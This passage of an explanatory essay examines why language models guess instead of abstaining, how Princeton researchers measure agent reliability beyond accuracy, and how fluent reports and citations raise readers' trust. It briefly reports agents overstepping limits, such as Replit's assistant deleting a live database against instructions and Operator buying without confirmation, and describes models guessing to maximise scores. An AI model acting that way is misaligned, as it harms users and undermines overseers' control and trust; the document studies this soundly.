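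News reports confuse the two. Voss (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", which matches Carbon's rate at a medium level of reasoning. If the model is right about as often at that level as at the high level, fewer than 2% of all its replies are wrong.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 moved into first place on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The table below compares it with three models from the autumn. The values are published results, except for all the wrong-answer figures, Fable's hallucination rate and Opus's accuracy, which are approximations calculated from those results.

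| Model | Right (share of all) | Wrong (share of all) | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer chances to guess. The share of all replies that are wrong shows how many errors a user can expect, but the hallucination rate is a better test of Kalai and colleagues' view because it covers only the questions a model can't answer correctly. The model with the best net score still guesses wrongly on more than half of those questions.

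### Does changing the scoring change behaviour?

Telling a model that abstaining is better than answering wrongly doesn't have much effect by itself. Every model in AA-Omniscience's launch results received that instruction, but GPT-5 at its high setting still got about 49% of the questions wrong and 39% right, with a hallucination rate of 81%. This fits the view that models learn to guess in training and that one sentence in the prompt can't undo the habit.

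Changing the reward during training seems to work better. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained models to state a confidence with each answer. They rewarded the models for right answers and for stating high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong. This made the models' confidence much more accurate than training on right-or-wrong rewards alone, without making their answers worse. That is good evidence that rewards matter, although stating low confidence isn't the same as declining to answer.

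Google's recent models show that a leading developer can greatly reduce guessing. They don't show that new benchmarks were the reason, since Google could have changed many things between models. Greater ability alone doesn't explain a low hallucination rate, because Jackson and colleagues found that larger models knew more but didn't consistently guess less. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium reasoning and 11% at high, so extra reasoning may sometimes lead a model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have admitted it didn't know.

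The benchmarks have only partly changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the company's overall index of model ability, and avoiding hallucination 5%. These weights are enough to discourage some guesses. If Carbon guessed on 100 more of every 1,000 questions and got half of those guesses right, its accuracy would rise by 5 points, adding 0.5 to its index score. But its hallucination rate would rise from 11% to 26%, subtracting about 0.75. Most of the remaining 85% of the index still comes from tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

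Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 paper, now has a version closer to the paper's proposal. Artificial Analysis includes the exam's multiple-choice questions in a separate index and adds an option to decline to answer.

A confidence threshold also works only if a model's confidence closely matches how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that the stated confidence of eleven older models averaged 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time, with the worst overconfidence on hard questions. A model like that would answer many questions it should decline, even if the penalty for wrong answers were set correctly.

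### What abstention costs

A model that abstains more often also withholds some answers that would have been right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared Argon with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, on the previous version of the questions. Argon had a lower hallucination rate (15% against 51%) but also lower accuracy (50% against 63%). For every 1,000 questions, Argon gave about 500 right answers and 75 wrong ones, while Astra gave about 630 right and 189 wrong.

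When right and wrong answers carry equal weight, the two models have nearly equal net scores, 42 and 43. Astra scores much higher under right-or-wrong marking. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, as it does for t = 0.75, Argon gets 275 points and Astra gets 63. Astra might suit a programmer who can test each answer in seconds. A doctor who would act on the answer has good reason to prefer Argon, even though it leaves more than 40% of the questions without a full answer.

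Some of Astra's extra right answers may come from greater knowledge rather than guessing. The comparison also doesn't show how either model would respond to a stated penalty of 3, and Astra might abstain far more often if it had learned to take such penalties into account. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions so that the same model could answer more readily when unsure for the programmer than for the doctor.

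Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, raised a commercial objection in *The Conversation* in 2025, arguing that users who are used to confident answers would abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance. If so, companies would still have a reason to let models guess even if every benchmark stopped rewarding it. The objection is weaker for professional work, where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, than for casual use, where people may never discover the mistake.

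### Agents that can search

The argument about facts that appear only once matters less for agents, because they can look up a fact such as a birthday, but it still applies when they answer from memory. Search also depends on what the model already knows. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get useless results.

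The agent also has to recognise when it needs to search, and a model that overestimates its memory will search too rarely. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that have little knowledge but acknowledge its limits may be particularly suitable for work with tools. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, answered only 16% of their questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of just 26%.

The argument about marking applies to agents almost unchanged. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. On SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix faults in real software, a faulty fix and no fix both score zero, so the agent might as well submit something. Grading reports can create the same incentive. The agent's notes for the doctor's report on relapse omitted how long the second trial had followed its patients. A grader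 with a checklist might give a mark for "both trials followed patients for 12 months" and none for admitting that the length was missing.

But confidence thresholds are harder to apply to a report than to a single question. The 2025 paper suggests treating a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though it notes that degrees of error would be more natural. Suppose a report makes 20 independent claims and the agent is 90% sure of each. The chance that all 20 are right is 12%, so with t = 0.75 the agent should withhold the whole report, although about 18 of the claims are probably true. To reach 75% for the whole report, it would need to be 98.6% sure of every claim. A sensible penalty would have to apply to each claim separately, so that the agent could drop or flag the doubtful ones and keep the rest.

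Many of an agent's errors aren't guesses. If it misreads a 20% relapse rate as a 20% reduction, it may have no doubt about the number, and a penalty for wrong answers wouldn't make it abstain. An agent that has researched the wrong question can also be confident, and even correct, about everything it found. Incentives explain why an agent guesses when it notices that it lacks information, but they explain much less about the errors it makes without noticing a problem.

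Some tests have begun to penalize agents for making things up. In a benchmark of legal work built with the legal AI company Harvey, Artificial Analysis checks the agent's work against the documents for the task. Work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This removes the reward for inventing a missing fact in otherwise good work. But the score is zero rather than negative, so an agent that is likely to fail anyway still loses nothing by making something up.

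## The view that reliability is separate from ability

Kalai and colleagues object to benchmarks that reward guessing. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University criticize most benchmarks for reporting only an agent's accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right. They argue that this average hides how an agent fails. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how regular, predictable and harmful their failures are.

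### What an average hides

The Princeton paper starts from agents that seemed capable in internal tests and then failed in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. New York City's chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) reports that the chatbot gave different and incorrect answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question.

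Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have long considered more than average performance. US aviation rules require flight-critical software to respond the same way every time, and set a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. Rabanser and colleagues compared practices in these and other industries and found four recurring concerns, which they applied to agents.

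Consistency means behaving the same way when nothing has changed. An airline's agent is inconsistent if it approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two. The study also measures whether the agent takes similar actions, in a similar order and at a similar cost.

Robustness means coping with changes that shouldn't matter, such as a tool that times out, dates in a new format, or a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to test agents, has adopted these definitions.

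Predictability means that an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. The paper defines safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks its rules and how much harm results. Two agents can have the same accuracy even if one sometimes misnames a folder and the other sometimes permanently deletes documents.

### Measuring consistency

To measure consistency, the researchers run each task several times. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, that task scores (2p − 1)². The agent's score is the average over all T tasks:

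outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. With five runs, the score is 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

This formula treats regular failure as no worse than regular success. Another measure, pass^k, counts only success. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, defined it as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent has made n attempts at each task and c of them succeeded, the estimates are:

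pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five attempts at a task. Both attempts succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so pass^2 is 0.6. At least one attempt succeeds in every pair, so pass@2 is 1. A programmer who can test several versions of the code and keep one that works cares about pass@2, while an airline whose customers each get one attempt cares about pass^2.

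Two agents could both score 80% on 100 tasks, one because it always fails the same 20 and the other because it has an independent 80% chance of succeeding on each task.

| | Always fails the same fifth | Fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |

(These are the values over a very large number of runs. With only five runs per task, chance agreement would lift the random agent's consistency to about 0.49.)

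The first agent is easier to manage. If it always fails when a customer pays with two cards, the airline can send those customers to a person and trust the agent with the rest. The airline can't do this with the second agent, because its failures aren't confined to one kind of request.

But voting can correct random failures, as it did in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A majority vote over five attempts would raise the second agent's accuracy to 94% and leave the first at 80%.

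Real agents fall between these extremes. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight of eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. GPT-4o could evidently do some tasks almost every time, and METR later found a similar mixture in GPT-5's results.

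### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, open files or run code, each with one short correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

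In the paper, the researchers ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its word choice, which left only smaller sources of variation, such as rounding in the hardware. They also had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In further runs, they renamed data fields and made tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they used GPT-4o to check the logs for broken rules.

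Accuracy rose steeply over the 24 months, but the paper reports only small gains in reliability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online version of the results, combines consistency, predictability and robustness into one score, giving each a third of the weight. The oldest and newest of the 15 models, both small and fast for their time, compare as follows (averages over the two benchmarks):

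| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Across all the models, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The airline tasks in τ-bench allow only a limited set of actions, which may make steady behaviour easier than on the open web.

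Consistency was low, though not as low as it first seemed. *New Paper*, an article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on an early version of the study, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. Four readers spotted a mistake in the formula behind those numbers, which gave zero to any task whose runs didn't all agree. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the tracker's page on GAIA, lists scores from 0.58 to 0.84 with the corrected formula. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 0.60, which means it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on at least two in five questions.

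Agents tended to take the same kinds of action across runs, but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

Most agents lost little accuracy when tools failed, but the test was mild. The study triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten would survive all three retries, so an agent would see an error in roughly 2% of its calls.

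Rewording the questions lowered accuracy more, especially on GAIA. Princeton University's *Provider*, the tracker's page on Google's models, gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a rewording score of 0.69, which means its accuracy fell from 47% to about 32%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88, so its accuracy fell from 79% to about 70%. On the open web, a slightly different reading of a question can lead to an entirely different search. Some of the rewordings also changed the task. One of the paper's examples names France and Paris, which the agent originally had to work out from the location of the Eiffel Tower. A rewriter that adds information may also drop some, which could explain part of the lost accuracy.

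Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, however, they got no better at discrimination, which is telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash made far fewer mistakes than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its discrimination score was 0.57, compared with 0.77 for the older model. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

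On the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Newer models broke fewer rules overall. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports violations in 64% of runs, compared with 6% in Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

### How far the scores are independent of ability

The Princeton researchers designed their measures so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically mean higher reliability. The predictability score doesn't fully achieve this, and it accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that claimed 90% confidence in everything would score 0.33 if it were right 17% of the time and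 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time, even though its confidence would be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The improvement in reliability that doesn't come from accuracy may therefore be even smaller than the overall scores suggest, which supports the researchers' view.

A different weakness of the consistency score is that it can hide progress that users would notice. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku answered 13% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 79%, yet both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency because Haiku failed about as consistently as Flash succeeded.

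OpenAI's models show the same pattern on the airline tasks. Accuracy rose from 60% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for GPT-5.5, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching page for GPT-5.5. There are only 26 tasks, so we can infer the task counts behind these scores. The scores fit three runs per task, not the five in the paper, with some runs succeeding and others failing on six tasks for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5.

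By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 succeeded every time on 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 18 or 19. An airline would consider that a large improvement in reliability. Pass^3 rose from about half to about 70%, but the consistency score barely changed. The difference in consistency amounts to one task, which is too little evidence to say whether GPT-5.5 is more consistent than GPT-5.2.

### Objections and replies

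The study used only two benchmarks, which cover very little of what agents do, and only one harness for each. Rabanser and colleagues accept both points and plan to test widely used harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. The problems they fixed in their own harnesses show how much a harness can affect results. An early version of the GAIA harness left the correct answers in a folder the agent could open, and a missing software component made the agent fail every question that came with an Excel file. Failures like these would look perfectly consistent even though the model didn't cause them.

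The results are also becoming dated. In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 models, none released after May, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.2. The newest models it includes fit the earlier pattern. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Another difficulty is that the single reliability score depends on the weights the researchers chose. On GAIA, an agent with 26% accuracy scores 0.82, higher than the 0.79 for GPT-5.5, which has 63% accuracy, though few users would prefer the first agent. According to a review of the early version on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, the paper gives little guidance on choosing weights for a particular use, and the score could count the same quality twice if, for example, consistent models also tend to be well calibrated.

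The authors reply that users can change the weights or leave out a measure. Someone who wants an agent to brainstorm has good reason to drop consistency, since an agent that offers the same ideas every time isn't much help. The authors also say they chose their measures before running the experiments, so the results couldn't influence the choice. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The separate measures are more useful than the total, and the evidence that agents are inconsistent and sensitive to rewording doesn't depend on the weights.

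The most basic objection is that enough ability would make the distinction pointless, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. The appendix to the Princeton paper concedes this but calls it "practically vacuous", because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. The paper argues that until agents are nearly perfect, it matters whether they fail on the same tasks each time or at random.

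This reply is strong at 80% accuracy but weakens as accuracy rises. An agent with 80% accuracy can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.36 to 1. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so high accuracy leaves little room for inconsistency on the tested tasks. It doesn't guarantee robustness, because an agent can do very well with a benchmark's exact wording and much worse with a customer's.

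Reliability could still be improving fast enough, even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that if the trend in their early results continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%, though they give no measurement to support this.

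In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The Princeton measures don't provide that probability because, according to the paper, nobody has yet specified what conditions an agent will meet or exactly what counts as a failure. It is unclear, for example, whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by breaking a rule. The scores can show that one agent is steadier than another on these tests, but not how long either would run before making a serious mistake.

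### Assisting a person and acting alone

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues call it augmentation when someone does and automation when the agent's output is final. An agent that gets 90% of tasks right can be a good coding assistant, because the programmer tests the code and rejects what doesn't work. If the same agent issued refunds on its own, one customer in ten would get the wrong result.

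Review reduces harmful errors in proportion to the share of mistakes the reviewer catches. If a person checks the work of an agent with 90% accuracy and catches nine of every ten mistakes, errors remain in 1% of tasks. An agent working alone would need 99% accuracy to do as well. If the reviewer catches only half the mistakes, errors remain in 5% of tasks.

The Princeton researchers suggest that agents acting alone where the stakes are high would need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. A service that handles 10,000 requests a day would make 100 errors a day at 99% accuracy, ten a day at 99.9%, and one every ten days at 99.999%.

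Companies may also have to pay for an unsupervised agent's mistakes. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. When Air Canada refused the refund, he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked elsewhere. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay damages.

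A company could have staff review only some cases, letting an agent handle those it is sure about and pass on the rest. This requires good discrimination more than good calibration, because the agent has to pass on the cases it would get wrong. An agent with a discrimination score of 0.57, like Gemini 3.5 Flash's on GAIA, would keep many of those cases.

Someone who reads a research report before acting on it may not have checked it, even though having a human reader makes the work look like augmentation. A programmer can test code by running it, but the doctor who asked about relapse would have to open the trial to notice a condition that the report left out. If she relies on the report alone, nobody has reviewed that part of the agent's work.

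## The view that the main danger is persuasive presentation

Some researchers think the main danger is that an agent's report looks like careful work even when it isn't. A doctor who reads a report without opening the clinical trial it cites has to judge the report by how well it reads, how long it is, how it is organised and whether its claims have links.

Before language models, twenty clear pages with sixty references were reasonable evidence of care, because someone who hadn't read the sources would have struggled to write them. Suppose half the reports that reach a manager are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones but only 20% of the careless ones have full references. Then 80% of the fully referenced reports are careful. If software now adds full references to every report, only 50% of the fully referenced reports are careful, and a manager who still trusts them as much as before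 will trust too many.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, use "epistemia" to mean accepting AI output because it is plausible and coherent, without verifying it. They suspect the risk is greater than with a search engine, because a model gives one decisive answer, while a list of search results might show sources that disagree.

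### Fluent and friendly wording

Communication researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared chatbots that differed in both wording and correctness. Users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

That doesn't prove the users missed the errors. Suppose a curt, correct answer scores 5 out of 7, an error lowers the score by one point and eloquent wording raises it by one. An eloquent wrong answer would then also score 5, even though users had marked it down for the error. But a reader who sees only one answer, and has only an overall impression of it, still can't tell whether it is wrong but well written or correct but badly written.

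A conversational style seems to have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". People often assume that machines lack human intuition, and the conversational style weakened that assumption. Sundar adds that a chatbot's answer seems tailored because it addresses the user's exact question. A deep research report is less chatty, but it does this too.

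Liao and Sundar also found that fact-checking tools can restore some scepticism if people use them. The Russian newspaper Век, in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), reports that the study had 477 participants and that only about half of people check. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also gave people a way to check a chatbot's answers. Its use depended on the person, with some participants always checking and others never doing so. In the same study, a warmer chatbot led people to agree with more of its wrong answers.

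An average rate of checking can therefore be misleading. If half of a company's staff check everything and half check nothing, the average is 50%, but every error in a report to the second group goes undetected.

### Citations and how often readers check them

Citations let readers check a claim, but they may also raise trust when nobody looks at them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame and the consulting firm Deloitte tested this with 303 people in March 2024 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the software cut to three sentences.

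Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five per answer. For some of those who saw citations, the software ran a Google search on the answer and cited the top results. For the others, it picked links at random from searches on other people's questions.

Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones.

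Participants checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. That figure is generous, because the researchers counted a check whenever someone rested the mouse pointer on a citation, which displayed the web address, even if they never opened the page. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 114 never checked one, and the other 83 checked citations on an average of 2.3 of their ten answers.

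People who checked the citations trusted the answer less. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or seeing a citation's address may have caused the doubts. Answers with random citations got an average rating of 7.55 from people who checked them, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

In a much larger experiment, reference links raised people's trust in AI answers, and broken or hallucinated links raised it as much as valid ones. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed text from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 people, a representative sample of US adults. The text answered nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

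Ding's participants did trust random links less than relevant ones, perhaps because random links are easier to spot than other bad links. If a question about the moon comes with a link to a recipe site, the address alone shows that the link is wrong. A hallucinated link can look right until someone opens it. An agent's faulty citation can be even harder to spot, because the page may exist and cover the right topic. In the doctor's report, the sentence on relapse linked to a review of the same drug's side effects. The address could well contain the drug's name, and she would have to read the review to find that it has no relapse figures.

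Light checking can still reveal that a report is unreliable as a whole. Suppose 10 of its 60 citations are faulty and the reader has a 10% chance of checking each one properly. She has a 65% chance of finding at least one bad citation (1 − 0.9^10), which should make her suspicious of the rest. But if only one citation is faulty, and it supports the sentence she plans to act on, she has a 10% chance of finding it.

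Li and Aral also tested a design that should make readers more careful. They coloured parts of the text green where the AI's confidence was high and orange where it was low. Some answers had only orange parts and others had both colours, and the colouring lowered trust whether it showed high or low confidence. A company that wants users to trust its product therefore has a reason to add links, even bad ones, and to hide how uncertain its model is. However, the experiment measured trust, and a reader who trusts an uncertain answer less may be judging it better.

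### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, Marcoccia and colleagues studied whether people still admit ignorance when an AI answer is available. Everyone got the same six questions about films and could decline to answer any of them. Only some could consult an AI model.

The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get wrong. They asked about small visual details, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. People seldom write about such details online, so a model that learned mainly from text would probably make them up. The model was wrong almost every time. From the second experiment on, participants who received advice saw one of three answers the model had given earlier.

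In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those with access to it declined 6% of the time. In the second, the rates were 44% and 3%, the largest fall in any of the five experiments. Participants in the third also rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%.

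In the last three experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fourth experiment people could choose whether to see the AI's answer, and in the fifth it appeared automatically. The table gives the results for these two experiments, with the share of wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

| Condition | Without AI: right / wrong / declined | With AI: right / wrong / declined |
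|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money | 28% / 40% / 32% | 11% / 87% / 2% |
| Advice on request, money | 27% / 32% / 41% | 16% / 76% / 8% |
| Advice shown automatically, no money | 27% / 38% / 35% | 7% / 92% / 1% |
| Advice shown automatically, money | 27% / 34% / 39% | 14% / 79% / 7% |

Putting money at stake helped a little in the fourth experiment. Participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they gave more right answers. But with AI available they would still have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without it and nothing if they had declined every question.

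Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, people who had no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. This drop depends on the choice of questions and on the model, because people who follow wrong advice give wrong answers. When the researchers asked newer models the same six questions, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave acceptable answers to five by the paper's marking guide, so someone who copied either model would have scored 83%.

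The fall in "I don't know" answers is more informative, but it has two possible explanations. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film trivia right could reasonably expect it to do so again, and a confidence of 76 would be about right for a source that is correct three times in four.

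The results do show that people failed to notice when that expectation was wrong. Some evidently gave up right answers of their own, since the AI group attempted more questions but got fewer right. That is unusual, because people normally give advice too little weight and move only about a third of the way from their own view towards an adviser's. The paper acknowledges that it remains untested whether people would stop admitting ignorance to the same extent with an AI that is usually right.

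Participants in these experiments lost at most 10 cents per wrong answer, and a doctor or lawyer has far more reason to be careful. But the answers were short, and in the last experiment people saw them without asking, much like the summaries above search results. Long reports with links would probably be more persuasive, but none of the five experiments tested them.

### Reports, government papers and court filings

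Professionals have published AI errors too. In 2025 KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, published a paper on the benefits of AI that an investigation found to be full of hallucinations (Moon 2026, *A report on the benefits of AI*). *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale 2026) includes a warning from GPTZero that hallucinated citations are becoming more common. GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI-written text, so it benefits from this worry, but anyone can check whether a cited study exists.

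In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for an Australian government report on the welfare system. The report cited academic work that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher spotted the faults after the government had accepted and published the report. A corrected version disclosed that the work had involved GPT-4o, but it left the recommendations unchanged. The recommendations may have been sound all along, but they didn't depend on the false references, which had made the report look better supported than it was.

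*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents.

In the best-known court case, from 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions dealing with hallucinated material had more than 500 entries by November 2025. Lawyers have an advantage over most readers because their opponents have a strong motive to look up every case they cite, while a company's internal research report has no opponent to check its sources.

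These cases are weak evidence about agents in particular. The New York lawyers used ChatGPT as an ordinary chatbot. Deloitte named a language model as part of a larger set of tools, which doesn't establish that an agent did the research. An invented reference in a published paper could come from either kind of system. An agent that opens its sources should be less likely to cite a study that doesn't exist, and its typical errors, such as citing a real page that doesn't support the claim, are harder for outsiders to find. The public record therefore probably overrepresents invented references relative to misread numbers and missing conditions.

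### Whether readers would do better without AI

A list of failures doesn't give a failure rate. If 500 court filings contained invented cases and lawyers had used AI in 50,000 filings, the rate would be 1%. If they had used it in 5 million, the rate would be 0.01%. The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. A rising count could mean that the tools are getting worse, that more people are using them, or that more people are looking for mistakes.

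A stronger objection is that people usually do well to follow an AI's answer if the AI is usually right. The film experiments help to show how accurate the AI needs to be. In the fourth experiment, people who had no AI and no money at stake got 28% of answers right and 40% wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, they would score −12 per 100 questions. Someone who always copied an AI would beat that if the AI were right more than 44% of the time. If each wrong answer lost three points, the AI would need to be right more than 52% of the time.

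An AI has to be more accurate to help an expert than to help a layperson. Suppose a doctor, working alone, would answer 70% of questions correctly, get 5% wrong and look up or refer the other 25%. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, she scores 55 points per 100 questions. Copying an AI that answered every question would beat that only if the AI were right at least 89% of the time. So the same AI could improve a layperson's answers and make an expert's worse, especially if it led the expert to stop saying "I don't know".

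People without AI also rely on imperfect sources. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test is narrow, and chatbots may handle well-known propaganda better than an obscure clinical question. Still, a reader who switches from a chatbot to a page of search results may see more falsehoods.

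Readers don't accept everything an AI writes. Li and Aral showed participants the same text, either labeled as AI-generated or presented as ordinary search results, and people trusted the AI version less. Readers may already be adjusting to the fact that polished text has become easy to produce. But they don't seem to adjust for the quality of the links, and a general distrust of AI text lowers their trust in right answers as well as wrong ones.

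Experts may also check more than the volunteers in these experiments, since they know which claims look odd and have a reputation to lose. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on automated advice when they were accountable for accuracy. Education alone doesn't seem to make people more sceptical, since people with a college degree in Li and Aral's experiment trusted AI answers more than people without one, although links raised trust more among the less educated. But people with degrees may not know the subject they are asking about, and neither this study nor Ding's tested specialists on questions in their own field.

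Polish does no damage if everything in a report is right, so better agents would reduce the problem, though perhaps not in proportion to their improvement. If 10% of an agent's reports contain errors and a reader catches half of those, 5% of reports get past the reader with errors. If a new version makes errors in only 5% of reports but the reader trusts it enough to stop checking, just as many get through. Those errors would also be harder to correct later, because nobody would have looked at the sources.

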